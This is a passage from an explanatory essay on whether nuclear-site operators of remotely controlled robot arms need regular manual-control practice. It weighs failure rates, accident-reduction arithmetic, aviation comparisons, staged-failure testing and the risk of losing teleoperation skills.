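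Suppose the better robot fails 0.4 times a year, and the site can make 95% of those failures safe with an automatic stop and a winch. Someone then has to steer the robot about once in 50 years. If regular practice reduces the share of those takeovers that end in an accident from 30% to 10%, it prevents one accident every 250 years. Keeping all eight operators in practice would be hard to justify for that, and a specialist team shared between sites might be enough.

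If half of the failures need prompt steering because they get worse while the robot is stopped, the same practice prevents about one accident every 25 years. The 32 half-hour sessions take only 16 hours of operators' time a year, though the site also has to pay for instructors and a mock-up. The practice would almost certainly be worth it for a plant handling plutonium.

Aviation regulators expect every pilot to keep manual flying skills because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air to wait for a specialist. Many robots can stop, so a nuclear site may not need every operator to keep manual skills. Those skills are no help if a fault also disables the manual controls. A site that expects this kind of failure would do better to spend its money on a second arm or independent controls.

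Estimates like the 95% above need testing, which instructors could do by staging failures in a mock-up and checking whether operators can make each one safe without steering the arm. If the operators succeed in all 60 of 60 varied tests, the site can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 failures of those kinds need manual control. But these tests provide little evidence about failures that nobody thought to stage, and the operators Bainbridge described were there partly to deal with those.

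Lost skill is also hard to rebuild. Once the last experienced teleoperators have retired, a site that discovers a new kind of failure may have nobody left to teach teleoperation. It would be safer to reduce the number of trained people gradually, starting with work where no known failure needs an urgent response, and to keep a few instructors in practice until the robot and its recovery tools have a long record with real material.
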